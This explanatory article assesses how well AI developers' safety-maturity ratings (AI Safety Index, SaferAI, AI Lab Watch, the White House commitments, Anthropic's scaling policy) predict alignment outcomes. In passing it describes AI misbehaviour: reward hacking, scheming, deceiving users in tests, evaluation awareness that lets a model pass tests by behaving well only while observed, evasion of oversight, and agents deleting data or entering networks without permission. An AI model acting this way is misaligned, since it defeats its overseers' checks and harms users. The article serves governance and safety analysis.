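# Indicators of safety maturity in AI developers and how well they predict alignment outcomes

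## What is safety maturity, and what should it predict?

Safety maturity is the degree to which an AI developer has defined its safety practices, funds them, follows them and lets others check them. Developers here are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Outside groups rate these companies' safety practices. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives letter grades to eight of them. Each grade is a composite rating, which combines many separate observations about a developer into one score.

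People who look up the grades usually want to know how likely each company is to build and release a powerful system that does not do what people intended. The raters did not observe this likelihood, and their grades may or may not help predict it. Testing whether they do requires a forecast precise enough that evidence could count against it.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) defines a system as aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. Nobody can show that a system will pursue the intended objectives in every situation, so the practical standard is adequate alignment, meaning that the system pursues what its developers and users intend reliably enough for the power and access they give it. A chatbot that ignores an instruction once in a thousand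 conversations is a nuisance, but an agent that fails as often while controlling a bank's payment system is not adequately aligned.

### An idea from software procurement

The word "maturity" comes from a US government request of the 1980s. The government wanted a way to judge the companies that wrote its software, and in 1986 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on one. Watts Humphrey arrived there from IBM that year with a scheme that his colleagues had adapted from Philip Crosby's 1979 book on quality management, which describes five stages in how a company takes up quality control. The scheme grew into the Capability Maturity Model. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, give its five levels:

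1. **Initial.** Work is ad hoc, and success depends on individuals.
2. **Repeatable.** Basic project management lets the organisation repeat earlier successes on similar projects.
3. **Defined.** The organisation has a written standard process, and every project uses an approved version of it.
4. **Managed.** The organisation measures its process and its products, and acts when the numbers leave set limits.
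5. **Optimizing.** It uses those measurements to find the causes of defects and change the process.

"Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1" defines process maturity as the extent to which a process is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective". If a process has to be effective to count as mature, then maturity predicts good results by definition, and the prediction can't be tested. Safety maturity here means having practices that a developer defines, funds, follows and opens to checking. This leaves out effectiveness, so whether mature developers get better results remains an open question.

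Paulk and colleagues claimed that maturity helps to predict results. If ten projects of the same size were all due on 1 May, they wrote, then as the organisation matured, the average delivery date would move closer to 1 May, the dates would vary less, and the organisation could set earlier targets. But they were predicting cost, schedule, functionality and quality rather than safety. They also admitted that very few organisations had reached levels 4 and 5, and that they had described those levels partly by analogy with other industries. They warned that forecasts are less reliable for unprecedented systems, because new technology makes results more variable, although they thought mature practices would still catch problems earlier. That warning matters a good deal for AI, because a new model can often do things that none of its predecessors could. The pace of AI development matters too,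 because Paulk and colleagues estimated that most steps up the scale take about two years, while AI developers release new models every few months.

Maturity models have since spread well beyond software. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) mentions earlier models for cybersecurity and privacy, and builds one for AI on the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The scale in *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) runs from companies with no risk management framework, through those that borrow one not written for AI, to those that use an AI-specific framework throughout the organisation and dedicate resources to keeping it current.

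The written part of safety maturity is the easiest of the four to observe. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that says which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Such scores describe commitments, which can differ from practice. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported a persistent gap between published frameworks and what companies do, and also found independent oversight inadequate. Safety engineers call the extreme case "paper safety", in which a safety document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Similarly, users of the original maturity model too often mistook its short questionnaire for the model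 itself.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Raters cannot observe safety maturity directly, so they infer it from observable facts called indicators. Leading indicators, such as test programmes and audits, are available before harm occurs. Lagging indicators, such as accident rates, record harm after it occurs.

*Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), a guide from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, uses a car assembly line to show how leading and lagging indicators work together. In one year, 22 workers were hurt by tripping over tools and air hoses. The number of trips is the lagging indicator. The company starts clearing the floor daily and tracks how often it does so, which is the leading indicator. In one version of the example, workers clear the floor every day but people keep tripping, because the clean-up happens in the afternoon and the floor is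 cluttered again by morning. The clean-up record is perfect, and the company has to compare it with the number of trips to learn that the clean-ups aren't working.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) builds that comparison into its voluntary guidance for chemical plants. The guidance covers process safety, which means preventing rare major releases, fires and explosions rather than everyday injuries. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) asks for one leading and one lagging indicator for every critical safeguard. It lets near misses count as lagging indicators, because waiting for a real explosion would be too late. It also warns that audits may check only that the right systems are in place, not whether they achieve the intended safety.

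For an AI developer, the share of models it tests for dangerous capabilities before release would be a leading indicator, and the number of security incidents its models cause would be a lagging one.

### What it takes for an indicator to predict

Predictive validity is how well an indicator measured now forecasts an outcome observed later. An entrance exam has it if applicants with higher marks later get better degrees. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) asks whether AI test scores predict performance in real deployment. Agreement among indicators does not establish predictive validity. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that indicators may agree because they share a bias. For example, three ratings could agree for this reason if they all draw on the same company documents.

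A real correlation between an indicator and an outcome can still mislead if a third factor, called a confounder, affects both. For AI developers, the obvious confounder is the capability of their models. A rich company can afford a large safety team and can also train a more capable model, which has more ways to cause harm. If that company is compared with a small one whose model is too weak to break into computer systems, having a large safety team will seem to cause break-ins.

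The usual tool for comparing ratings with outcomes is rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that says how closely two orderings agree. It suits maturity scales because these are ordinal: level 4 is above level 2, but nothing makes it twice as good. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of things in the ordering and d is the difference between each one's two ranks. Suppose raters order five developers A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and a later count of incidents orders them B, A, C, E, D from fewest to most. Four developers have moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. That looks impressive. But five developers can stand in 120 orders, and 8 of those agree with the rating at least this well, so chance alone would do it about 7% of the time. Any test of company ratings runs into this problem, because there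 are so few companies.

Rank correlation can also reveal a confounder. *Safetywashing* (2024) combines many capability tests into one score per model, then computes Spearman's correlation between that score and each safety benchmark across models. A high correlation suggests that the safety benchmark mostly measures capability.

### Three outcomes, two of them observable

"Alignment outcome" can mean three quite different things, and a rating might predict one and fail on the others.

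The nearest to hand is the measured misbehaviour of a released model: how often it deceives its user in a test, say, or engages in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing what was asked. Researchers can repeat these measurements and compare companies. What the results imply about real use is less clear. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of such properties and found none with high external validity, that is, none whose findings carried over convincingly from the test setting to deployment. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence, by which they mean that the evidence points that way with serious gaps, and they say explicitly that this is not an estimate of probability. (Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, and three of the six authors are affiliated with the institute that publishes the AI Safety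 Index.)

Incidents in real systems, such as an agent deleting a customer's data or entering a network without permission, show directly how models behave outside the laboratory, but incident counts are hard to compare. A model with more users has more chances to cause an incident, and a company that monitors its models carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

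The outcome of most concern is the deployment of an advanced system that is not adequately aligned. Nobody has observed this, and today the only data can come from two nearer outcomes, misbehaviour and incidents. Waiting for direct evidence may not help much. Uuk and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to run a realistic test for the most dangerous properties responsibly, and that after the most severe failures people might be unable to detect what had happened, trace its cause or recover. So no one can measure how well a safety rating predicts this outcome. Researchers can measure how well it predicts the two nearer outcomes, but they need separate support for the claim that the result carries over to much more capable systems.

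### A simple decomposition

It helps to break the unobserved outcome into steps. For a given system, let

- p be the chance that training produces an inadequately aligned system,
- u the chance that the developer's tests miss the fault, if there is one,
- r the chance that the developer deploys the system although its tests found the fault.

The chance of deploying an inadequately aligned system is then

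p × [u + (1 − u) × r]

The bracket adds the probabilities of the two ways a faulty system can be released: the tests miss the fault, or they find it and the developer deploys the system anyway. The formula assumes that a developer always deploys when its tests find nothing, and that a system no longer counts as faulty once the developer has really repaired the fault. It covers only likelihood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk in the engineering sense also includes how severe the harm would be.

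All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | p | u | r | Chance of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less mature developer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| More mature developer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.084 |
| More mature developer, next model harder to test | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.192 |

Better tests and firmer decisions cut the chance by more than half. If the same developer, with the same staff and policies, then trains a model that is harder to test, nearly all of that gain disappears, but any rating of the developer's practices would stay the same. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize a test, could have this effect, because a model that behaves well only during tests will pass them.

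Greater maturity therefore lowers u and r, while greater capability can raise both, because a more capable model can be harder to test and worth more money. If the developer in the last row kept a promise never to release a model with a known fault, r would be zero but the chance would still be 0.18, because no release policy can reduce it below p × u. Testing also has gaps, and Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks in which none covered self-replication or the evasion of human oversight, though developers' private tests may do better.

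Maturity can also lower p, and perhaps it should do so first. Feakins and colleagues observe that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the case for its safety. They criticise much recent work on AI safety arguments for relying on final tests.

Nobody knows the real values of p, u or r. US aviation rules can require that failures which prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead and use them as a stand-in for risk. These thresholds are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. Such a threshold identifies a possible harm but not how likely it is.

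Spending enters the formula in three places. It can buy capability, which may make faults harder to find. It can shorten the time for testing if investors expect an early release or a rival is close behind, as in economic models of AI races; Paulk and colleagues saw immature software organisations drop reviews and tests when projects ran late. Or it can pay for safety work, which lowers p and u if the work is good. Money may also buy more frequent releases. With the invented figures, three independent releases at 0.084 each carry a combined chance of about 0.23, slightly more than a single release by the less mature developer. Whether a larger budget raises or lowers the chance depends on how the company divides the money and how much time its release schedule leaves for testing.

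## What do public ratings of AI developers measure?

No public rating of AI developers estimates p, u or r. Raters rely almost entirely on what companies write down, test, publish and promise, assuming that better practices make a bad release less likely. The main exceptions are a few indicators in the AI Safety Index that record how models score on safety tests and what harm they have reportedly done, and so bear on the two nearer outcomes.

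### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of the Index in July 2026. The Institute's staff choose the companies and collect the evidence, and outside experts grade the companies. For this edition, the staff chose nine companies based on their standing on Arena (a public leaderboard of AI models), their continued investment in leading models, and their region. DeepSeek had no model in the leaderboard's top ten at the time, but the staff kept it for one more edition.

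They then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk Assessment** (6 indicators): whether the company tests its flagship models for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders test them before release, and pays people who find flaws.
- **Current Harms** (9): results on four sets of safety benchmarks, protection of safeguards and of user privacy, watermarking, military work, and the company's record of serious incidents.
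- **Safety Frameworks** (4): how the published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk.
- **Existential Safety** (4): the company's strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of models used internally, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers.
- **Governance & Accountability** (4): the company's legal structure, and its policies and record on whistleblowing.
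- **Information Sharing** (10): what the company publishes about its models, which voluntary codes it has signed, how it reports incidents, and whether it supports or opposes safety regulation.

The evidence goes up to 3 June 2026. Most of it is public, including policies, research papers, benchmark results, press reports and system cards (documents developers publish about a model's abilities and tests). The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey about things companies rarely publish, including how they test models that only their own employees use.

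Seven reviewers from AI research and governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. The grading scale describes absolute standards, so all nine companies could have earned an A. Reviewers had no fixed weights within a domain, so one could grade mostly on dangerous-capability tests and another mostly on outside review. The staff averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get the overall score.

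| Developer | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
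| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Reviewers judged Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed, and Anthropic was the only company to publish both the standing instructions it gives its models and a specification of how they should behave. OpenAI had the highest unrounded score in Risk Assessment, for its wide range of tests and its use of outside testers. But the reviewers found large gaps even at the top-scoring companies. No company had run a controlled experiment on how far its current flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its own tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were using the model widely before outside testers had finished all their tests.

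The top three companies lead in every domain, but the order below them varies by domain. In Current Harms, the domain closest to outcomes, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both score higher than Meta, which has a published framework while they have none. Meta's grade reflects incidents as well as benchmark results, as reviewers cited a jury finding against it over children's safety. Comparing the Index with past incidents is therefore partly circular, because those incidents already affect the score.

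The overall score also includes many things that have little to do with alignment, such as watermarks, user privacy and military contracts. These may matter a great deal, but they don't make a model more or less likely to pursue goals that nobody intended. Existential Safety, which deals with alignment most directly, makes up one sixth of the score.

The five companies that answered the survey, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, are also the top five in the ranking. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Perhaps more careful companies are more willing to answer questions. But answers also give the reviewers more to credit, and taking part in the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, so the score partly measures cooperation with the rater.

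### Rounding and small differences

The published letters don't quite reproduce the published scores. On the Index's scale a B+ is worth 3.3, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and a D+ 1.3. Anthropic's six domain grades therefore give

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

while its published score is 2.66. The difference arises because each letter is a rounded average. If the reviewers' grades in a domain average 2.9, for example, the scorecard may show a B-, and the remaining 0.2 still counts towards the overall score.

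The Future of Life Institute states no rounding rule, but the scores suggest that it rounds down. Recomputing the companies' scores from their letter grades gives too low a figure for all nine, and every overall letter on the scorecard is the highest grade that the company's score fully reaches. (The report's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but the scorecard gives it a C.) Anthropic received a C+, although its score of 2.66 is much nearer to a B-. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, the same reviewer grades would give Anthropic a B- and OpenAI a C+, and only Mistral would fail, instead of three companies. eWeek's headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), would then be wrong.

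The scores are more informative than the letter grades, but their second decimal means very little. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given Alibaba Cloud a D+ instead of a D, its average in that domain would have risen by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01, enough to close the gap. Closing the 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind and Meta, by contrast, would take a change of more than two grade steps by every reviewer in every domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed or put error bars on the scores.

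### How stable the ranking is

The first edition appeared in November 2024 and rated six companies on 42 indicators. Meta got an F, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The next three editions gave the companies the grades below. The summer 2025 edition listed Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
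| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | F (0.33) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have held the first three places, in that order, in all three of these editions. Fortune (2025) reported that the order below them in winter 2025 was xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. By summer 2026 Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

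For the eight companies in both of the last two editions, Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.79, but that figure depends heavily on the top three. Among the other five companies the correlation is only 0.1, so their order in December 2025 barely predicted their order in July 2026.

Some of this movement must reflect real events. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors, and xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition. But the criteria also changed. The summer 2026 edition added indicators on serious incidents and military work to Current Harms, where xAI got an F. With so few companies, the two effects are hard to separate. A forecast several years ahead could reasonably rely on the gap between the top three companies and the others, but not on how the others are ranked.

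### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, reads far fewer documents and scores them in much more detail. It produced the study by Stelling and colleagues, which covers the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that kept a promise, made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, to publish one. These include the best-known developers, smaller ones such as Cohere and the Emirati company G42, and the chip maker NVIDIA.

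In its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI also gave credit for system cards and research papers. It stopped because a system card records what a company did once, unlike a framework, which is a standing commitment, and because large companies publish more. This change affects comparisons between years. Google DeepMind, which publishes a lot of safety research, lost second place to OpenAI in the 2025 ratings, possibly in part because its research no longer counted.

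SaferAI derived its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework gets 0% on a criterion that it doesn't mention, 100% for exemplary treatment, and 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% in between. Commitments worded as "we may" score lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. SaferAI then took weighted averages within four dimensions (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process) and gave the dimensions equal weight. Anthropic's four scores were 26, 21, 41 and 49%, which average to 34%.

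That was the highest of the twelve scores. OpenAI was second with 33% and G42 third with 24%, though SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Unlike the Index, the study includes the reasoning behind each score, so readers who disagree with a judgement can find it and substitute their own.

SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. Its practices would include G42's risk committee of senior managers, OpenAI's safety advisory group and NVIDIA's regular emergency drills. Companies well outside the leading group hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

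AI developers would gain more from copying each other's best practices in governance than in risk analysis. A developer that combined all of these practices would score 75% in governance, against a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle there is adoption, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. In risk analysis, the same developer would score only 39%. The methods needed to score higher may not exist yet.

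These scores are somewhat old. The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026.

### Narrower and older ratings

Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch (2025) scores what companies do as well as what they promise. It has seven categories with fixed weights. The largest are risk assessment (27%), prevention of scheming (21%) and contributions to safety research (14%). Scheming means that a model secretly works towards goals its developers didn't intend. As of 13 July 2025, Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025.

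The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, measures only what companies tell the public about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in the 2025 edition, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Part of that fall may come from new criteria and newly rated companies rather than growing secrecy. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked in the middle, whereas the AI Safety Index gives Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and Meta a D+. The Transparency Index covers what went into a model, while the AI Safety Index focuses more on how a company handles extreme risks and regulation.

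In April 2026 a team at UC Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against a list of high-priority risk management practices. According to eWeek, the team found that the four companies followed the practices to varying degrees, and called for better documentation and controls in risk assessment and in the management of models after release.

A company's score depends heavily on the standard used. In an earlier exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge checked companies against 42 practices for AI developers from a British government paper on AI safety, and found that none met more than 82% of them. SaferAI's best score is 34%, but it measured companies against an ideal borrowed from industries with decades more experience. Neither percentage is a probability, and the difference between them is not evidence that companies became less safe.

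### Where the raters disagree

Five developers appear in all three of the broad ratings from 2025.

| Developer | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | 2.64 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 1.76 |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | 1.06 |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | 1.23 |

SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score. (Stelling and colleagues, who discuss this disagreement, quote Google DeepMind's AI Lab Watch score as 20%.) The one-point difference is negligible on a scale where a single judgement moves a criterion by 10 to 25 points. The difference in the size of the gap needs explaining, because SaferAI rates the two companies about equally and AI Lab Watch rates Google DeepMind far higher.

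The ratings differ mostly because each rater reads different material. Meta's framework describes concrete scenarios of how a model could lead to a catastrophe, and commits the company to watch for new risks after release. Google DeepMind's is vaguer, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI scores only these frameworks, so Meta does well. On AI Lab Watch, Meta gets 28% for contributions to safety research and 2% or less in every other category. After weighting, research supplies 3.9 of Meta's 4.6 points, and the strengths of its framework add little to its score.

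Stelling and colleagues say that the ratings complement one another because they measure different aspects of safety practice. That is fair, but these differences make it harder to use "safety maturity" as a single quantity. SaferAI measures one of its four parts, how well a developer has defined its practices, and gives credit for promises about the other three. The broader ratings add evidence about tests and research that companies have actually carried out. If a company can be strong on one part and weak on another, its ranking depends on how the rater weighs the parts, and so does any forecast that uses the ranking.

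The three ratings partly agree on how these five companies rank. Spearman's correlation is 0.7 between SaferAI and each of the other two ratings, and 0.8 between AI Lab Watch and the Index. All three place Anthropic first, and none places Meta or xAI above third. With only five companies, though, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

The raters also share material. The Future of Life Institute's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence that SaferAI supplied, and its Existential Safety domain draws on Stein-Perlman's tracking of safety research. The Index's reviewers make their own judgements. In summer 2026 they gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-, although both companies had revised their frameworks by then. Still, the shared material makes the raters' agreement about Anthropic weaker evidence.

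The raters agree that every company is doing badly on the questions closest to alignment. No company in the summer 2026 Index got higher than a D+ for Existential Safety, and six of the nine got an F. On AI Lab Watch, the best score for preventing scheming was 8%. In SaferAI's study, the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and nine of the twelve companies got 0% for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk.

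These low scores are worrying in themselves, and they also make the ratings less useful for prediction, because a measure that nearly every developer fails can't distinguish between them. The differences in overall scores therefore come largely from other things, such as published policies, testing for misuse and whistleblower protection. Those may correlate with the ability to align a powerful system, but the ratings can't show that they do.

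### What raters cannot see

All of these ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It left out spending on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies rarely publish that figure. It also warns that focusing on documents may undervalue safety culture, the habits and attitudes that determine, for instance, whether an engineer who finds a problem delays the release.

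Raters have to decide how to treat a company that discloses nothing, and the Index's reviewers disagreed about this. Some found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there either. A lack of disclosure is also hard to compare across countries. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments than American ones, perhaps partly because they are subject to binding rules, such as those on security assessments before release. The institute therefore gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law, but lets each reviewer decide how much allowance to make.

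SaferAI's method can underrate a company that has strong internal practices but writes little about them, and overrate one that writes detailed commitments and ignores them. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. Their criteria also give credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. A company can earn credit for setting a dangerous-capability threshold even if a model would already be dangerous before reaching it, and for hiring an auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems.

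A rater can see that a company has tests and a rule for acting on the results, but usually can't see how well either works.

### The case for publishing grades

The raters argue that public comparisons show what is feasible, whether or not the ratings predict outcomes. A company can't easily call a practice unrealistic when a competitor has already committed to it. SaferAI uses its 54% figure to make this argument. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence hoped that its comparison would encourage a "race to the top", and published a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own scores. The Future of Life Institute lists specific improvements for each company and says they would raise future scores with relatively modest effort.

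Meta may have improved its safety practices partly because of its public grades. It got an F in 2024 and ranked fourth by summer 2026, after publishing a more detailed framework and running more tests. But Meta also had new leadership, and it faced new legal obligations in Europe and the United States, as did the other four companies that published and updated fuller frameworks in the same period. There is no similar group of unrated companies to compare them with, so it's impossible to say how much the grades contributed.

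Companies can raise their grades with modest effort, which also makes the grades weaker indicators. A company can publish a whistleblowing policy in a week and may score higher for it, but its models will behave as before. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. In the Index, the Future of Life Institute reports that four of the leading companies have weakened their pledges to pause development, and it describes stated commitments as "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

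## Do AI developers do what their safety policies say?

Ratings based on documents could still predict outcomes if companies reliably did what the documents say. To check whether they do, outsiders need promises specific enough to test and independent evidence of what the companies did, and both are scarce. A few promises have been specific, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give alignment research a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but most are much vaguer.

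Whether a developer follows its safety policies matters for alignment outcomes mainly because it affects r, the chance that the developer deploys a system even though its tests found a fault. A company that ignores its own release rules has a higher r than you would expect from its safety framework.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. All the companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws.

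*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, using each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company got a point if these gave enough evidence that it was doing what the indicator describes. On average, companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

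The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them scored zero. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so protecting them is one of the more serious promises. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government, and only those two had tested for every kind of risk that the commitments list. The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking audio and images, but half of the companies made no models that produce either, so they could earn those points without doing anything.

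A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. The companies had mostly not promised to publish any, so an average of 53% doesn't mean that they broke 47% of their promises. A company may guard its weights well and say little about it, because a detailed description would help thieves. The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues relied on what the companies disclosed and left out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

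So the study compares promises with disclosures, and even that comparison was difficult. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. If each said yes about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. For instance, the companies committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, and it's hard to say what would break that promise.

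The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies do. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers were already working in ways that fit the commitments. They recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they changed because of it.

The promise that companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit was easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. But SaferAI gave low scores to the twelve companies that kept the promise, which suggests that a company could keep it by publishing a weak framework.

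### The pledge to pause

A company's most direct promise about r is to stop when its safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic made one in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company originally promised to pause training more powerful models if its scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Anthropic had revised the policy three times by May 2025 without dropping that pledge.

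Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the company's earlier unconditional commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls this the most significant update of the policy yet. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the second list on its own.

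Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. First, if Anthropic has such a model or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will delay until it reduces risk at least as well as they do.

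Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one company is careless. One close competitor rules out the first situation and one careless competitor rules out the second, so both become less likely as more companies catch up with the leaders. Anthropic also decides for itself whether either situation has arisen, and admits it will often lack the information to know.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

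This argument depends on how the other companies would respond to a pause. If they carried on as before, a pause would do little beyond removing Anthropic's own contribution to the risk. It would be worth much more if they slowed down too, because of public pressure or because they had less reason to hurry. Anthropic says that the situation it fears hasn't arisen yet, so the new rule is based on a forecast. And if every leading company reasons this way, each can justify continuing by pointing to the others. Version 3.0 makes this slightly harder by requiring both Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company to approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role.

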